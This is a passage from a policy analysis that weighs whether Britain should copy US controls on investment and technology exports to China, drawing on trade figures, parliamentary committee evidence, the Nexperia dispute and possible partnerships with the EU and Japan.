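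Neither the report's summary nor its chapter headings mention British investment in Chinese technology. The red zone would not obviously cover such investment, because a Chinese AI start-up is not a British capability. Ministers could extend the red zone to include it, since the committee also asks them to say which forms of economic engagement with China should be off limits.

Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, said that Britain must shape its own relationship with China or risk having it "shaped for us in Washington or Beijing", according to Nation.Cymru's *UK Government is ‘making up China policy as it goes’*. Washington already influences British investment in China, because the US rule on outbound investment applies to some London funds. The government has until 2 January 2027 to reply to the report but does not have to accept any of its recommendations.

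### How much British money is involved?

Nobody seems to have published a count of British deals with Chinese chip, AI and quantum companies like the one CSET made of American investments in AI, but some individual deals are public. In early 2021 Baillie Gifford, an Edinburgh fund manager, co-led a $400 million funding round for Horizon Robotics, a Beijing company that designs AI chips for cars. An American fund making the same investment today would at least have to notify the US Treasury, while a British fund would not have to notify anyone.

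The national totals are less helpful. British investors held about £14 trillion of assets abroad in 2024, according to Clifford Chance, but that figure covers every country and most kinds of asset. Dowden's "very small proportion" could mean a thousandth of that, which is £14 billion, but it could just as well mean a few million pounds. Official data do not show China to be a significant destination for British investment, according to Al Bawaba's *UK weighs responding to America's new China investment policy* (2023).

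Grzegorz Stec, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, told the Business and Trade Committee that Britain has more invested in China than Germany has if Hong Kong is included, despite Germany's large car factories on the mainland. Much of the British investment in Hong Kong is unrelated to chips. It is in banking, insurance and property, where British companies have worked since colonial times.

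But Goodman said that most British investment in China goes into the Hong Kong stock exchange. A British pension fund may therefore own shares in a blacklisted company such as Zhipu, perhaps only because it bought an index fund.

Official statistics have three weaknesses here:

- **Size.** Statisticians count a stake as direct investment only if it carries at least 10% of the votes. Venture funds often buy less.
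- **Route.** They usually record the first country the money reaches. If a London fund buys 5% of a Shenzhen chip designer through a Cayman Islands holding company, the deal appears as a small shareholding in the Cayman Islands.
- **Industry.** Published figures use broad industries, such as manufacturing or information services, so a quantum start-up would not stand out.

The committee had similar trouble establishing how much China invests in Britain. Goodman said that China provides 0.1% of foreign direct investment in Britain. Stec told MPs the same day that Chinese investment in Britain was the highest in Europe, at about 85 billion since 2020, without giving a currency. That total seems too large for the period and looks more like a count since 2000. The two witnesses were probably also measuring different things, since official figures can miss Chinese money that arrives through other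 countries.

If MPs can get such different answers about Chinese purchases of British companies, which the Investment Security Unit examines every week, the figures for small British stakes in Chinese start-ups must be far less reliable. Supporters of a British rule have not shown that the sums are large, and the lack of data does not show it either.

### The EU's attempt to find out

The European Commission admitted in a January 2024 white paper that Europe also knew too little about its outbound investment to judge the risk. On 15 January 2025, it recommended that EU members review their investors' deals outside the EU in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology.

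The Commission asked members to look back to the start of 2021 and to include company purchases, joint ventures, new factories, transfers of know-how and venture capital. Members were to report on progress by July 2025 and in full by 30 June 2026. The Commission and the members would then consider whether the risks called for new measures.

The recommendation has no legal force, so a government that did little faced no penalty, and members could choose how to collect the information. No EU-wide control on outbound investment appears to have followed. The recommendation also does not single out China, so if a French company buys a Cambridge AI firm, the deal counts as an outbound investment for France to review.

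This is roughly what Dowden proposed for Britain, but with a published list of technologies, a period to study and dates for reporting. Britain could have used the same outline. The Commission's slow progress suggests that a voluntary review takes years. The American rule came out while the Commission was still deciding what to ask its members.

### What Britain could do

Ministers have five main choices, from advice to a full copy of the American rule:

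| Option | Law it would need | What it would catch that present rules miss |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance for investors | None | Nothing by compulsion, though careful funds might drop some deals |
| Monitoring | None for a voluntary review; existing statistics law could support a compulsory survey | Totals and trends, but probably not individual deals |
| Compulsory notice | Probably a new act | Deals with Chinese companies that have no link to Britain, including small stakes |
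| Ban on named companies | Sanctions regulations, which Parliament would have to approve | Any British purchase of shares in those companies |
| Copy of the American rule | A new act | Most private deals in listed technologies, and British citizens who direct them for foreign funds |

**Guidance** could start immediately. The government's security advisers already publish advice for start-ups on suspicious investors, and could write similar advice for funds, such as checking who a Chinese company's customers are and whether it is on the Entity List. Guidance can also discourage help that is hard to define in law, such as introducing a chip designer to a good engineer. But a fund that expects to make ten times its money may ignore the advice.

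**Monitoring** would answer the question governments have been asking since 2023. The Office for National Statistics can already oblige companies to answer its survey of foreign investment, and could ask them for more detail on China. But the law keeps those answers confidential, so officials could not easily use them to pursue a particular deal.

The NSI Act lets ministers demand information, but only for the purposes of the act. Stec told the Business and Trade Committee that China's government already makes companies disclose their supply chains when they apply for licences, so the British government could ask for the same information at little extra cost. This would work for a manufacturer that buys Chinese magnets, but not for a venture fund.

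**Compulsory notice** would go further, because officials would learn who had bought what. The NSI Act itself requires a link to Britain, so ministers would probably have to ask Parliament to change it. The number of notifications should be manageable, since the US Treasury received only about 100 in the first 21 months of its scheme, from a much larger venture capital industry. A notice rule needs no prior agreement on which deals are dangerous, but ministers would have to decide how to respond to a worrying notice, because officials would have no power to stop the deal.

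Parliament could solve that by removing only the NSI Act's link requirement for British buyers in chips, AI and quantum technology. Ministers could then call in the Hangzhou deal, impose conditions or block it. This would suit officials who prefer to judge each case, and the Investment Security Unit already does such reviews. It would not cover a fund that bought 5% of a company without gaining influence, but that fund would also give the company less help.

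**A ban on named companies** is the quickest way to stop particular deals. The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 lets ministers impose sanctions in the interests of national security, and they have used it to forbid investment in Russia without banning all trade. British citizens and companies would have to obey the ban anywhere in the world. Investors would only have to check a list of names.

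A list is a weak tool because governments tend to name well-known companies, which least need a British venture fund. A small start-up would probably not be on it.

**A copy of the American rule** would cover the most investments and be the hardest to write. TheCityUK pointed out in 2023 that the proposed American definition of an AI system could cover many kinds of ordinary software. It also asked how far along a chain of funds and holding companies an investor must look for a Chinese target. A London asset manager might run a Luxembourg fund for investors from ten countries, and that fund might own a holding company that owns the Chinese start-up.

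London's international business makes these problems worse. According to TheCityUK, foreign institutions held 62% of the shares traded on the London Stock Exchange, compared with 18% in the United States. The American rule covers anyone physically in the country, so an exact British copy would apply to a Singaporean manager who approved a deal during a week of meetings in London. Parliament could limit the rule to British citizens, residents and companies, but foreign funds could then run the same deals from offices in London with foreign staff.

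Ministers would also have to choose whether to copy the current American rule or the much stricter draft of October 2026. The US Treasury may not finalise that draft until March 2027, so a British bill written before then could be out of date by the time Parliament debated it.

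## What would Britain gain and lose by matching the American controls?

To match the American controls, Britain would have to add limits that its law lacks, such as those on investment in Chinese technology, on renting out chips and on what citizens may do for Chinese chip factories. The benefit depends on whether Britain has anything that China cannot get elsewhere. Britain's losses would depend mostly on whether Beijing retaliates, because few British companies sell the affected goods and services.

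### The case for matching

British and American intelligence agencies share much of what they collect, so if China learned to read one country's messages, it would probably learn some of the other's secrets too. In October 2023 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. That suggests China wants British know-how, although export and investment rules do little against spying. *Comments to the UK Parliament Foreign Affairs Committee* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, urged Britain to draw red lines around AI, quantum technology and advanced chips.

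Better evidence comes from Imagination Technologies, which Britain let Canyon Bridge buy just after President Trump had blocked the fund's bid for an American company. Ron Black, Imagination's former chief executive, told the Business and Trade Committee that the fund had essentially one investor, a Chinese state company, and made one investment. Private equity funds normally have many investors and investments, partly so that no single investor can control them. Black said the fund's managers reassured him that the British government had vetted them.

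Ministers could block such a purchase today under the NSI Act, so the case is a weaker argument for new laws than it looks. But Black also described a gap that remains open. In Black's example, a British company legally licenses a graphics chip design to a Chinese customer for consumer electronics. A separate consultant then shows the customer how to increase the chip's bandwidth and adapt it for military surveillance, which can also be legal. Copying the American limits on citizens might not close this gap completely, because those limits focus on chip factories and the consultant works on designs.

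Supporters also expect Britain to get better access to American technology in return. AUKUS is their best precedent, since Britain and Australia had to show that their export controls were comparable to America's before they got easier defence trade. At the United Nations in September 2026, Andy Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States. Britain's Defence Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce will work with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to protect infrastructure, including sea lanes and airspace, and to develop systems that the two countries can use together. The United States would have good reason to share less technology with a partner that let it reach China.

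However, The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* mentions no condition about China, and Britain got the partnership without having an outbound investment rule. Washington may care more about other issues, such as how Britain treats American technology companies. Days before Burnham took office, British diplomats assured Trump officials that he would not target these companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

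The last argument is about who writes the rules. Sam Goodman of the China Strategic Risks Institute told MPs that Britain was "passively outsourcing" its industrial strategy to "the red lines of others". Goodman cited British steel policy, which American tariffs had influenced, and the government's refusal to let the Chinese company Ming Yang supply wind turbines, which many people attributed to the EU's concerns.

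The Dutch regained the licensing of two ASML machines by matching the American controls, but ASML gave them a strong bargaining position, and no British-owned company is as hard to replace. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump rejected Burnham's push for global AI rules through the G20, so partnership with Washington does not guarantee influence over its rules.

### What Britain trades with China

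The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee puts Britain's annual trade with China at £140 billion, or roughly 7% of its total trade, apparently including Hong Kong. The UK government's statistical factsheet *China* (2026) gives £107.2 billion, or 5.6%, for trade with the mainland in the year to March 2026. CBBC's *Key Facts about UK-China Relations* (2026) gives £130.6 billion for 2025, including Hong Kong.

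Britain buys more than twice as much from the mainland as it sells there:

| Year to March 2026 | Value | Share of British total |
|---|---|---|
| Exports to mainland China | £32.3 billion | 3.4% |
| Imports from mainland China | £74.9 billion | 7.6% |

Cars are Britain's largest goods export to China, at £3.5 billion, followed by medicines at £2.1 billion. But travel is worth more than both together, at £7.3 billion, which includes much of what Chinese students spend in Britain. British universities had about 150,000 Chinese students in 2023–24.

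China could do without most of what Britain sells it, because Britain supplies only 1.3% of its imports. If Beijing blocked a tenth of British exports to the mainland, Britain would lose about £3.2 billion a year, or a third of one per cent of all its exports. The economy as a whole would barely be affected, but some carmakers and universities would be in serious trouble.

Rain Newton-Smith, chief executive of the CBI, Britain's largest business lobby, told the Business and Trade Committee in April that CBI members say a growth strategy needs a China strategy. In evidence to what is now the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the China-Britain Business Council accepted investment screening and export controls in sensitive sectors, but argued that Britain needs Chinese partners in fields where China leads, such as batteries, renewable energy and robotics.

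### What China could withhold

China can do more damage by refusing to sell than by refusing to buy. It produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium and about 90% of its refined rare earths, which are used in the strongest magnets. Since August 2023 Chinese exporters have needed a licence to send gallium or germanium abroad, and have had to tell the commerce ministry who will use it and for what. The ministry can refuse or delay a licence.

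Beijing has used this system in step with the American controls. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS's large chip package, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and the magnets made from them, to any country. Some European car-parts factories soon stopped production lines because they had no magnets. In October 2025 it announced a rule for foreign goods containing as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths by value, which resembles the American rules on foreign-made products. China suspended that rule for a year after Trump and Xi agreed a truce.

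Britain would be vulnerable if China restricted gallium exports, because its compound semiconductor industry depends on the metal. The Cardiff company IQE grows thin layers of gallium arsenide and gallium nitride on wafers for phones, lasers and radar. It could buy recycled gallium or pay more to a supplier in another country, but there is little spare production outside China.

The Dutch dispute over Nexperia, the chipmaker that had to sell its factory in Newport, shows how quickly a minor component can become a weapon. Nexperia belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes chips in Hamburg and Manchester and sends most of them to Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging. The dispute developed within two months:

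- **30 September 2025:** The Dutch economy minister took powers over Nexperia under a 1952 law, citing fears for its technology and for supplies to European industry.
- **4 October:** China's commerce ministry barred the Dongguan plant from exporting.
- **Late October:** Honda cut production in North America, and other carmakers warned of shortages.
- **November:** China began to let some shipments out, and on 19 November the minister suspended the Dutch order.

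Goodman was still calling the dispute an "ongoing row" in May 2026, and told MPs that the Dutch government accuses Wingtech of transferring technology from the Manchester site. British ministers did not start the dispute, but the accusation gives them a direct interest in it.

In October 2026 China proposed to restrict or ban exports of 40 technologies, according to the American news site KSL. Twenty-three are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine, and the draft also covers some designs for AI and memory chips. It would bar companies from exporting AI agents designed for defence, or the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Exporting models with at least 2 trillion parameters could require permission. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is above that size, so British developers who build on Chinese open models could lose access to later versions. However, the proposal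 names no models, and it is unclear how China would apply it to files that anyone can download.

The draft is poor evidence of how China would treat Britain in particular, because China's technology catalogue applies to exports generally. One analyst told KSL that the changes were a response to Western governments' demands for technological sovereignty. Britain could face these limits even if it copied no more American rules.

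### Following a government that changes its mind

The Nexperia dispute also shows what can happen to an ally caught up in an American policy. On 29 September 2025, the day before the Dutch order, BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. This covered Nexperia, because BIS had listed its owner, Wingtech, in December 2024. Documents published by a Dutch court showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to win an exemption. Dutch ministers said they had acted for their own reasons. Six weeks after issuing the rule, BIS suspended it for a year as part of the truce with China, but the Dutch dispute continued.

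Washington has reversed itself on chips too. It opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026 and closed off much of the rental market in November. If Parliament had copied the American presumption against H200 sales in late 2025, British rules would have been stricter than American ones within weeks. Britain has also adopted the American link-speed test for AI chips, which was already out of date.

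Some British experts now see dependence on America as a danger comparable to dependence on China. Dan Spacie, writing for RUSI, says political concern about reliance on American technology has grown since Trump's re-election. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, warns of the risks of working with "a more transactional US". It recommends favouring providers from Britain and from allies other than the United States for critical infrastructure.

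The American order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026 strengthened this view. In *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, Saran (2026) concluded that Britain could not rely on its allies. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, cited the order as evidence that AI had become a geopolitical fault line, according to The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions*. The government has promised £1.1 billion for AI hardware, including £150 million to buy chips directly from British companies.

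A British chip industry on that scale could not replace American suppliers. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said in April that five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing power (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*). She wanted Britain to become indispensable in a few parts of the industry, and did not suggest doing without foreign technology.

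Britain's dependence on America is a reason to be cautious about copying every American rule, but a poor reason to help China. Britain relies on American chips and cloud services whatever rules it sets for Chinese start-ups. Refusing to match the American controls could make that dependence more dangerous if Washington responded by restricting what Britain can buy.

### Would a British rule deny China anything?

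| Field | What Britain has | Where else China can turn | What matching would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Arm, with designs in nearly every smartphone; Imagination's graphics designs | Its own designers, often using the free RISC-V standard | Limits on design services, if the rule covered them |
| Compound semiconductors | IQE's wafers; the Newport factory, now American-owned | Taiwanese, Japanese and Chinese suppliers | Limits on British engineers helping some Chinese factories |
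| Quantum and cryogenic equipment | Refrigerators; several makers of quantum computers | Chinese makers; Finland's Bluefors, under the same EU limits | Very little, since the lists already match |
| Universities | Research in all three fields | Universities in other countries | Licences to show controlled know-how to some foreign staff in Britain |
| Finance | London's investment funds | Chinese state funds and investors from other countries | Limits on investment and the help that comes with it |

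Britain has its largest market share in **chip design**. But Arm is owned by SoftBank, a Japanese company, and already assumes that London and Washington would not license its most powerful designs for China. A complete ban would hurt Arm, which earns about a fifth of its revenue in China, and would push Chinese companies faster towards RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions that anyone can use without paying a licence fee. Alibaba announced a server-grade processor design based on RISC-V in 2025. Arm's older designs would be hard to replace at first, because so much software runs on them, but banning those would go beyond the American controls.

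In **compound semiconductors**, the scarce resource is skill. Black, who helped to assemble a £300 million fund to buy Newport Wafer Fab, told MPs that what mattered was "those 200 people in the factory who know how to do it". The NSI Act can stop a Chinese buyer from taking over the factory, but British law would usually let an engineer resign and work for a competitor in Shanghai. Requiring a licence for such work could deny China some of this skill, but an exact copy of the American rule would miss many of these engineers, because it covers factories that make advanced logic and memory chips and most compound semiconductor plants make neither.

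**Cryogenic equipment** has attracted political attention out of proportion to its sales. Oliver Dowden singled out cryogenics when he promised a review of exports and outbound investment, according to The Quantum Insider's *UK Tightens Controls on Quantum Computing Exports* (2024). Oxford Instruments' NanoScience division, a leading British maker of refrigerators for quantum computers, had revenue of £59 million in its 2025 financial year. Even if every sale had gone to mainland China, that would be less than 0.2% of Britain's exports there.

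The division made a £1 million operating profit that year, according to The Quantum Insider's *Oxford Instruments to Sell Its NanoScience Business to Quantum Design International* (2025), and Oxford Instruments agreed to sell it to the American company for up to £60 million. Ministers allowed the sale in December 2025 on condition that the business keep making and servicing the refrigerators in Britain to meet demand from government projects. The UK government's *Acquisition of 100% of shareholding in Oxford Nanoscience Limited* (2025) gives continued access to refrigerators with national security applications as the reason.

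Controls already burden smaller firms in the field. Cryogenic, a British company with sales of £15.8 million, had shipments detained at the border, and its founder complained that two government agencies were not working together, according to Made Here Now (2023). Chinese laboratories have built their own refrigerators. Stricter rules would take a larger share of business from companies like Cryogenic than from Arm, and restricting these smaller firms would affect China less.

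**Universities** teach unwritten skills that a Chinese engineer cannot easily buy, but many other countries also have good physics departments. The main gap is Britain's lack of a deemed export rule, which Aline Doussin, a trade lawyer, raised with the same MPs. Such a rule would affect far more people than one on venture funds, including many researchers with no link to the Chinese state.

Britain could deny China very little **finance** by acting alone. British direct investment in mainland China was £16.5 billion at the end of 2024, or 0.9% of all British direct investment abroad. Supporters of a rule could cite the 79% rise in a year as a reason to act soon, though most of this investment is probably unrelated to chips or AI. The Hong Kong total is much larger. TRT World's *UK ponders reaction to US halt on tech investments in China* reported £77.6 billion there at the end of 2021, against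 £10.7 billion on the mainland. A British rule that left out Hong Kong would therefore be easy to avoid.

China could find other sources for most British goods and money, but British experts and designs are harder to replace. If Britain wanted to add to the American effort, it would do better to start by restricting expert help to Chinese chip and weapons companies than by banning small shareholdings. Investment rules would make more sense if the EU and Japan adopted them too.

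### Would China retaliate against Britain alone?

China has punished individual countries before. After Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020, Beijing put tariffs or restrictions on Australian wine, barley, coal and several other products. In 2021 it blocked most imports from Lithuania, which had let Taiwan open an office under its own name. In November 2025 it discouraged travel to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood after the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke about a possible war over Taiwan.

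None of those disputes began with an export control. When Japan and the Netherlands restricted chipmaking machines in 2023, China protested and introduced the gallium and germanium licences, which applied to every country. Britain's quantum and chip controls of April 2024 brought no known retaliation, and neither did its order to sell the Newport factory. In 2023 the head of ECJU, Rosemary Pratt, said that refusals for China had risen sharply and that she expected more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UK Seeing Increase in China-Related Export License Denials, Official Says* (2023). Refusals did rise further, and trade with China continued.

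So China seems unlikely to retaliate if Britain adds a few more entries to its export control list. An investment rule is riskier, because the American version names China, whereas Britain's list entries cover every destination. Keir Starmer took nearly 60 business and cultural organisations to China in January 2026, and in July the two governments discussed services, investment and market access in London, as Global Times reports. China could respond by stalling those talks, which would be hard to prove and harder to answer.

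Peter Hill, a former Downing Street aide and European Commission trade negotiator, said in a Reuters report carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026) that Britain could become "an easy target for the Chinese to whack" because it has no EU protection. China's embassy in London had already promised to "respond accordingly" to any discrimination against Chinese products, in a dispute mainly about electric cars.

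Hill is right that the EU has more to retaliate with, and since December 2023 EU law has let it respond jointly when a foreign government uses trade to pressure a member. But Lithuania and the Netherlands were both members when China acted against them, and the new law did not stop the Nexperia export ban. EU support evidently doesn't prevent disputes, though it may shorten them or make Beijing more careful about how far it goes.

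### Europe or Japan instead

Britain already follows the EU's control list closely, so working with Brussels would need little new export law. The car industry gives Britain another reason to work with the EU. Nearly 57% of the 717,000 cars built in Britain in 2025 went to the EU and 6% went to China. Britain wants its cars to count as European under the EU's proposed "Made in Europe" rules, which would reserve subsidies and government contracts for products with enough European parts.

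Before a summit in November 2026, key EU member states said that Britain would, in return, have to align with the bloc on trade protection and on conditions for outside investment. That could mean tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which Burnham would rather avoid. An early draft of the summit statement referred to a "trusted partnership", but a later one dropped the phrase. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, thinks Britain should be ready to consider "dynamic alignment" with the EU's approach to China, according to UA.News' *House of Commons committee criticizes Britain's strategy toward China*. According to its *Global Tech & Trade Policy Update*, the trade association techUK wants Britain fully included in the EU's Technology Sovereignty Package.

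Following the EU would not keep Britain out of a quarrel with Beijing. It would probably bring one sooner over cars, since the EU has tariffs of up to 45% on Chinese electric cars and Chinese brands' share of British car sales has doubled in a year, to 17.8%. The EU asks much less than Washington does on investment in Chinese technology, because it has only recommended that members study the subject. A British government that took the EU's approach could truthfully say it was acting with allies, but it would not have matched the American rule.

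Japan is a more natural partner in chips. It makes many of the machines and materials that Britain lacks, and a Japanese company owns Arm. In June 2026 the two governments agreed to "promote and protect" critical technologies, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership* (2026). They will explore ways to combine their strengths in AI chips, link quantum computers with conventional supercomputers and look for new ways to fund dual-use technology. The agreement fits Kendall's call in April for closer work with "middle power nations", reported in Business News Wales' *Technology Secretary Highlights Role of AI in UK Security and Economic Growth*.

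The commitments mostly concern research, investment and standards, and do not amount to a joint system of controls. But Britain could learn from Japan, which since May 2022 has required a licence to share controlled know-how with people inside the country who are under strong foreign influence, for example because a foreign government employs or pays them. A similar rule would let British universities treat most Chinese students like everyone else and focus on the few with obligations to Beijing. It would be easier to defend than a rule based on nationality, though it would rely on people disclosing who pays them.

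Neither partnership would free Britain from American law, which would still apply to the Nvidia chips in a London data centre. Britain, the EU and Japan could offer Washington more together than Britain can alone, because they have ASML's machines, Japanese tools and materials, and Arm's designs. They would also have more reason to expect Washington to consult them before it changes the rules.
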